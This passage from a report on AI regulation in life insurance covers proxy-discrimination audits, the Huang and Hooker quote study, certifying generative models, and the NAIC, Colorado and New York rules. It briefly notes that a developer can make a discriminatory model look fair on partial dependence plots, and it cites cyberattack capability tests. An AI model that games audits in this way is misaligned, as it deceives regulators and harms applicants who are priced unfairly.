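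In the white paper, Filabi and Duffy proposed that an independent third party collect data on race or an equivalent and run the analysis, which would also protect insurers from accusations of misusing the data. This is feasible in principle, since federal law already requires mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race and ethnicity, but it would need applicants' cooperation and probably some changes to state law. Until such data are available, an auditor could report the range of gaps consistent with the inferred data. A range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure, but it would often be too wide to determine whether an insurer had passed.

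### Audits that miss proxies

Even with perfect data on race, an auditor can miss a proxy by using the wrong statistics. In the test described earlier, the auditor adds race to the model and judges whether the change in a factor's weight is more than chance. Huang and Hooker show that standard practice treats the estimates with and without race as coming from separate samples. Both come from the same prices, so much of the uncertainty cancels out when they are compared. The standard calculation ignores this, which makes the test far too likely to miss a proxy.

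They demonstrated this with quotes from 34 auto insurers in Illinois, which the news organisation ProPublica had published. The quotes were all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents, and varied only by insurer and zip code. Huang and Hooker tested whether the state's measure of local risk was acting as a proxy for living in a mostly minority zip code. The standard calculation flagged none of the insurers. The corrected one found a statistically significant change at all 34, and at 16 the change exceeded 10%, the minimum that Huang and Hooker had set. At one insurer, Farmers Automobile, the weight on local risk changed by 22%, yet this was not statistically significant under the standard calculation.

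The study is better evidence against the standard method than against the insurers. Huang and Hooker chose the 10% minimum by judgement, and it decided some close cases, such as Geico Indemnity, which was above it at 10.2%, and Metropolitan Group, which was below it at 9.3%. The quotes are averages by zip code for one kind of driver, and the analysis controlled only for local risk and whether the zip code was in Chicago. An insurer might have lawful reasons for some of the remaining differences.

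The study also supports Filabi and Duffy's emphasis on outcomes. After those controls, all 34 insurers charged more in mostly minority zip codes, by $34 to $158 a year, and both the standard and corrected calculations showed the difference. Huang and Hooker found this from quotes alone, without seeing any insurer's algorithm. Their approach would be harder to copy in life insurance, because an auditor cannot easily invent an applicant with a medical history and blood samples. The auditor would need insurers' records of real decisions instead.

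Real decisions are also harder to manipulate. Huang reports in *When algorithms set your premium* that Hooker warned about partial dependence plots at a workshop in June 2026. These plots show how a model's average prediction changes as one input varies. To draw them, an auditor feeds the model combinations of data that may not exist in reality. A developer can make a discriminatory model produce fair-looking results on those combinations without changing any real customer's price.

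### Choosing the target outcomes

The College's summary suggests that an insurer could base its targets on its intended clientele, on insurance rates before it used AI, or on a more inclusive view reached by consensus. The first two are easy to measure but make weak standards. An insurer that aims at wealthy customers could justify making few offers to everyone else, and rates before AI may include the effects of past discrimination. Filabi raised this problem when she asked whether current offer and acceptance rates were a sufficient starting point, but she left the answer to industry and regulators.

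Measures of fairness can conflict, so more data will not settle the matter. In the version of the invented audit where group D is less healthy, applicants of equal health already have equal chances of an offer. The insurer could equalise the groups' overall offer rates only by favouring members of D over equally healthy members of C. Even if offer rates were equal, Huang points out that an insurer can charge a higher markup to a group whose members are less likely to shop around.

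Choosing between these aims is a political decision, and legislators have a better claim to make it than an industry body. Filabi and Duffy would probably accept a gradual approach. Filabi warned against rules so strict or quantitative that customers lose the benefits of the technology, and described certification and audits as a way to learn. Even so, someone must set a target before auditors can fail anyone.

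### Certifying generative models

Certification works best for a model that stays the same. A vendor may update a generative model several times a year, and the model can give different answers to the same question. An insurer might use a generative model to summarise medical records before another algorithm assigns the risk class. This counts as AI-enabled underwriting, but if the vendor has updated the model since it was certified, the certificate is little evidence of how good its summaries are now.

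The Society of Actuaries (2026) released research with MIT FutureTech on AI and the actuarial profession on 1 December 2026. Rosanes (2026), in *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates*, reports that the research found governance frameworks for deterministic models, which always return the same output for the same input, are straining under generative AI. The research is exploratory and covers actuarial work in general, so it does not show that certification would fail in life underwriting.

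Frequent audits could compensate for some of this weakness. An auditor could submit the same medical record many times, measure how much the answers vary, and repeat the test after each update. Huang and Hooker's protocol already requires auditors to record the model version with every quote. But their statistical correction assumes deterministic prices, so auditors of generative models would need other methods. A certificate would also have to expire whenever the model changed materially, which would make certification more expensive than a single statement before launch.

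### Sayre's alternative

Sayre proposes a faster approach that relies on the actuarial profession. State rules require every insurer to appoint an actuary, and US actuaries must follow national standards of practice. One of these, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, already lists what actuaries should consider when they choose risk characteristics, including the relationship with expected outcomes, causality and applicable law. Sayre would add fairness to the list. The profession could make this change across the country without waiting for state legislatures.

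Sayre acknowledges that the drawback is enforcement. The profession can discipline actuaries and even remove their credentials, but it cannot fine an insurer. Courts have used the standards to judge whether an actuarial firm was negligent, which adds some pressure. But the standards do not bind a vendor's data scientists, and an insurer's actuary may have no more access to the vendor's algorithm than the insurer's other employees.

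Sayre's plan also leaves the hardest questions open. The new fairness element would require a test for either unequal outcomes or proxies, and both tests may need data on race. Filabi and Duffy do provide for an outside body that could hold such data and compare insurers. The two proposals are compatible, since Duffy expected companies to certify that their models met actuarial standards. A revised Standard No. 12 could be one of those standards while the NAIC and the states worked on audits.

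## Reception and the rules that followed

### The legislators' questions

Filabi and Duffy received their most direct public response two months after publication, at NCOIL's spring meeting in Las Vegas. An NCOIL committee on race in insurance underwriting had finished its work in 2021 by resolving that NCOIL should review the use of AI in each line of insurance to ensure that it was not unfairly discriminatory. According to NCOIL's minutes, Representative Jim Dunnigan of Utah, who presided, introduced the session of 5 March 2022 as the first in a series to carry out that resolution.

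Two legislators asked questions. Senator Mills asked how many data aggregators there were and was not satisfied with Filabi's guess. He had heard of policies priced with 100 data points, doubted that so many companies could make money gathering them, and asked anyone who knew more for "a little tutorial". The number matters to the proposal because a regulator could examine three aggregators one by one, but with 300 it would have to rely on registration, spot checks or pressure from insurers.

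Dunnigan asked whether anyone could do the certification, and who the auditors would be. Duffy pointed to the proposal's self-certification and independent audit, but did not name an organization that could do the audit. The committee then turned to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under relaxed rules. The minutes record no vote on the proposal and no legislator speaking for or against it.

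### Later presentations and citations

Filabi and Duffy presented the framework again on 2 April 2024, at a summit on AI ethics held by The American College of Financial Services. By then regulators had begun to propose tests for unfair discrimination. The panel distinguished between regulators setting an objective test, such as a 5% threshold for disparate impact by race, and letting insurers develop their own. A common threshold makes insurers comparable, while an insurer that designs its own test can choose one it expects to pass. The panel did not settle whether there should be a single approach or who should have the authority to choose it.

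A white paper by Bestow, which sells software to life insurers, refers to a study by Filabi and Duffy on how AI models can discriminate unintentionally, but does not make clear whether it means Filabi and Duffy's article or their white paper. Eliason (2025) announced the Bestow paper in *Promise and precaution* with a call for "carrier accountability", which puts the responsibility on insurers, an approach Filabi and Duffy had argued was not enough.

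No insurance trade association is known to have published a formal reply to the article, and no regulator is known to have adopted its framework. The article appeared in the NAIC's journal, but according to the journal, the NAIC does not endorse the articles published there.

### How later rules compare with the proposal

States and the NAIC have nevertheless written many rules and guidelines on the same problems. The table compares these with the three parts of the proposal and shows whether each rule or guideline applies to the vendors.

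| Measure | Standards | Certification | Independent audit | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado governance regulation (2023) | For governance and records | Insurer's officer attests each year | No | Through insurers |
| Colorado draft tests (2023) | Numerical thresholds for gaps by race | No | No, insurers test themselves | Through insurers |
| NAIC model bulletin (2023) | For governance | No | Possible under vendor contracts | Through contracts |
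| NAIC accelerated underwriting guidance (2024) | Topics for regulators to examine | No | No | Through insurers |
| New York circular letter (2024) | Three-step test, no numerical limit | No | No | Through contracts |
| NAIC vendor framework (2025 draft) | For governance, models and data | Vendor's officer attests each year | No, but regulators may review | Directly |
| NAIC AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (2026 draft) | None | No | No, regulators review insurers' answers | Through insurers |

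### Colorado

Colorado enacted its law in July 2021, six months before the article appeared. In April 2022, Duffy and Filabi cited Colorado as a state that had already acted, and they also mentioned a similar bill in Rhode Island.

The law covers external consumer data and any algorithm or predictive model that uses them. An insurer discriminates unfairly if these data correlate with a protected characteristic and their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic. The outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs. The definition does not require intent, so an insurer could break the law without knowing it was using a proxy.

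The statute's effect on the hypothetical shopping pattern would depend on how the regulator measured that correlation. An insurer could justify a higher premium using the combined figures, but not using a model that included group membership. The statute does not specify which calculation to use and leaves the details to regulations.

Colorado's governance regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended it to auto and health insurers in 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their external data and models, document how they test for unfair discrimination, and have a process for selecting and overseeing vendors. Each year an officer attests that the company complies, and a company that cannot attest must submit a corrective plan. The attestation resembles Filabi and Duffy's certification, except that the officer vouches for the company's governance rather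 than for a particular algorithm before its launch.

In September 2023 Colorado also published draft outcome tests for life insurers. Insurers would infer applicants' race with BIFSG, the method based on names and addresses, and compare approval rates and premiums by race. They would have to investigate any statistically significant gap between a group and white applicants of at least 5 percentage points in approval rates or 5% in premiums per $1,000 of cover. To do so, they would test individual variables to find out which external data contributed to the gap.

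The draft let insurers adjust for age, sex, tobacco use, policy type and the amount of cover, but not for other aspects of health. In the invented audit, the 12-point gap would therefore lead to further tests even in the version where group D is simply less healthy. That is reasonable for a first screen, since the second stage examines the external data themselves. The screen could also miss a real gap, which is more worrying. With the 30% error rate in the earlier example, using inferred race would shrink the measured gap from 12 points to 4.8, and the insurer would avoid the second stage. Colorado had not adopted the draft, the most precise of these standards, by mid-2025.

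### New York

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued a second circular letter, which covers underwriting and pricing in all lines of insurance. Under the letter, an insurer should first assess whether its external data or AI has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it should determine whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the effect. Even if there is one, the insurer should look for a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose.

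The search for alternatives goes beyond actuarial justification. Suppose an insurer's model uses the shopping pattern, but blood pressure and smoking records would predict deaths equally well with a smaller gap between groups. The insurer could keep the pattern under an ordinary test of actuarial justification because it predicts deaths, but should consider replacing it under the letter.

The department suggests several statistical measures but sets no limit for any of them. If an insurer's results look acceptable on one measure and poor on another, as in the invented audit, the insurer cannot tell from the letter whether it complies.

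The 2024 letter gives insurers a much fuller method than the 2019 letter did, but they still examine themselves. Under the letter, they should test a system before using it, at regular intervals afterwards and whenever they change it materially, which would help with generative models that vendors update often. Insurers remain responsible for vendors' tools and cannot use a vendor's trade secrets as an excuse. Their notices should also state that applicants may ask which data led to a decision.

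### NAIC guidance for insurers and examiners

In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state can choose to issue. The bulletin interprets existing laws and, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* points out, is neither a model law nor a regulation. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written program for governing AI, with controls in proportion to the risk to consumers. It also recommends vendor contracts that give the insurer a right to audit or to receive reports from qualified auditors, where such terms are available, though an insurer with little bargaining power may not get them.

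In August 2024 the NAIC completed guidance on accelerated underwriting, the only NAIC document discussed here that was written specifically for life insurance. It lists topics for regulators to examine, such as the accuracy of data, the actuarial basis of models, and whether applicants can learn why an insurer refused them and correct mistakes. These topics overlap with Filabi and Duffy's standards, but NAIC regulators had been studying accelerated underwriting since 2019, so the overlap is not evidence that they borrowed from the article. The guidance does not specify how accurate or predictive an input must be.

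### The questionnaire piloted in twelve states

The NAIC developed a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to find out whether insurers follow such guidance. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers separately. The NAIC has since renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. As PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains, it is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law.

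Version 5.0 of the questionnaire, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four parts, in which insurers count their AI systems, describe how they govern them, give details of high-risk models and list the data these models use. Regulators can ask whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who developed it, and how the company tests vendors' systems. The data section has a line for race and ethnicity, which could reveal direct use of race in a state that does not forbid it. That line would not reveal a proxy for race that an insurer does not know it is using.

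Insurers also have some control over what regulators see. They set the criteria for high-risk models, and regulators may let them choose the threshold for reporting a model at all. An insurer that underestimates the risk of an underwriting model could therefore leave it out of the most detailed section. Version 5.0 reduces this danger by letting regulators request an inventory of models and an explanation of the threshold.

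In September 2026 the NAIC expanded the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. It did not add states as part of this change. The new draft has separate columns for generalized linear models, generative or agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) and other machine learning. The headline figures from the 2023 survey had combined these categories.

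Industry groups wanted to limit the questionnaire's legal effect. Hilton (2026) reports in *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* that the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) asked in February 2026 for wording to make clear that the questionnaire created no new requirements. Version 5.0 contains such wording about insurers' AI governance programs. The NAIC planned two more rounds of public comment before a vote on adoption at its November 2026 meeting.

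Even without new requirements, the questionnaire could make insurers write down what they do. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, spoke to the regulators in August 2026. He said insurers typically told him that they either did not use AI for underwriting or monitored it, and that their most consistent answer on governance was that a human was in the loop. He had learned most of this from conversations and had seen little documentation. The minutes are in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

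Imsirovic also raised a problem with certifying only the model. He cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models did 59% better on multistep cyberattacks when given ten times as much computation, without retraining. An insurer could similarly change the risk considerably by giving a certified model better tools or wider permissions. Certification would then have to cover the whole system and how the insurer uses it.

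### Registering vendors

All of these measures reach vendors only through insurers. In December 2025, the NAIC proposed direct oversight in a draft titled *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors*. Vendors would have to register before insurers could use their data or models for purposes such as underwriting and pricing. They would also have to give regulators access to documentation and test results on request, and a senior officer would attest each year that the vendor's governance program was effective.

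Of the measures compared here, this draft comes closest to what Filabi and Duffy wanted from vendors, and it goes further in some ways. A state could require a vendor to submit a particular model for review, and could reject the model. Under the draft, vendors should also let consumers see and correct their records, so that an error made early in the chain could be fixed at its source before more insurers bought the data. But the draft did not require an independent auditor, and the detailed standards for vendors' governance programs were still "to be developed".

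The ACLI objected that the draft "does not clearly identify the regulatory gap it seeks to resolve". It recommended making registration voluntary and limiting the framework to vendors of AI models, which would exclude data vendors. Its best argument is that insurers must check the models they buy anyway, so registration could duplicate that work. But if a hundred insurers buy the same score, each would have to check it, and each may lack the access to do so properly. The case for excluding data vendors is weaker, because Filabi and Duffy testified that aggregators are among the companies best placed to correct errors.

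Regulators agreed in March 2026 to start with a registry focused on governance and to cover pricing and underwriting first. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that they were considering industry comments that might narrow the conditions for registration. In July they published a new draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), whose first phase covers only property and casualty insurance. A vendor that sells mortality scores to life insurers would not have to register for that work until a later phase. The regulators heard comments on the draft in August and scheduled another meeting for 16 November.

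### The debate over a model law

The NAIC's bulletin and questionnaire rely on existing law, so they cannot provide the legal mandate that Filabi and Duffy's framework would need, but a model law could if states enacted it. In May 2025 the NAIC asked for views on whether the country needed uniform statutory requirements for insurers' use of AI (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Update on NAIC’s Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers*, 2025). Regulators put off a decision that summer and were still divided in the autumn (Hilton, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, 2025).

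Insurers' trade groups were united against a model law. Peter Kochenburger, the consumer representative who had defended disparate impact tests in 2024, wanted consumers to have a right to review and correct the data that insurers use about them, according to NAIC papers from December 2025. Such a right would help applicants with inaccurate records, but not those whose accurate data act as a proxy for race. It could therefore supplement an audit of outcomes but not replace one.

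The same working group's minutes for August 2026 cover the pilot and Imsirovic's presentation but include no discussion of a model law. In 2025, NCOIL produced its own model act on insurers' use of AI.

### Federal moves against state rules

President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Levy (2026) reports in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months later, states were increasingly doing so while Congress had stalled. Rozen and Shepardson (2026) report in *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* that two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill in June 2026 to prohibit states from regulating AI development.

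Such a ban might leave most of these insurance rules in place. They mainly govern how insurers use AI, so the McCarran-Ferguson Act would normally protect them unless the ban referred specifically to insurance. Rules for vendors would be easier to challenge, since vendors develop the models but are not insurers. A court might decide that requiring vendors to register does not regulate the business of insurance, and that the Act therefore does not protect the requirement.

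Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has since proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026). Insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI systems. Filabi and Duffy's framework did not include that safeguard, and periodic audits could not provide it because auditors review decisions after the system has made them.
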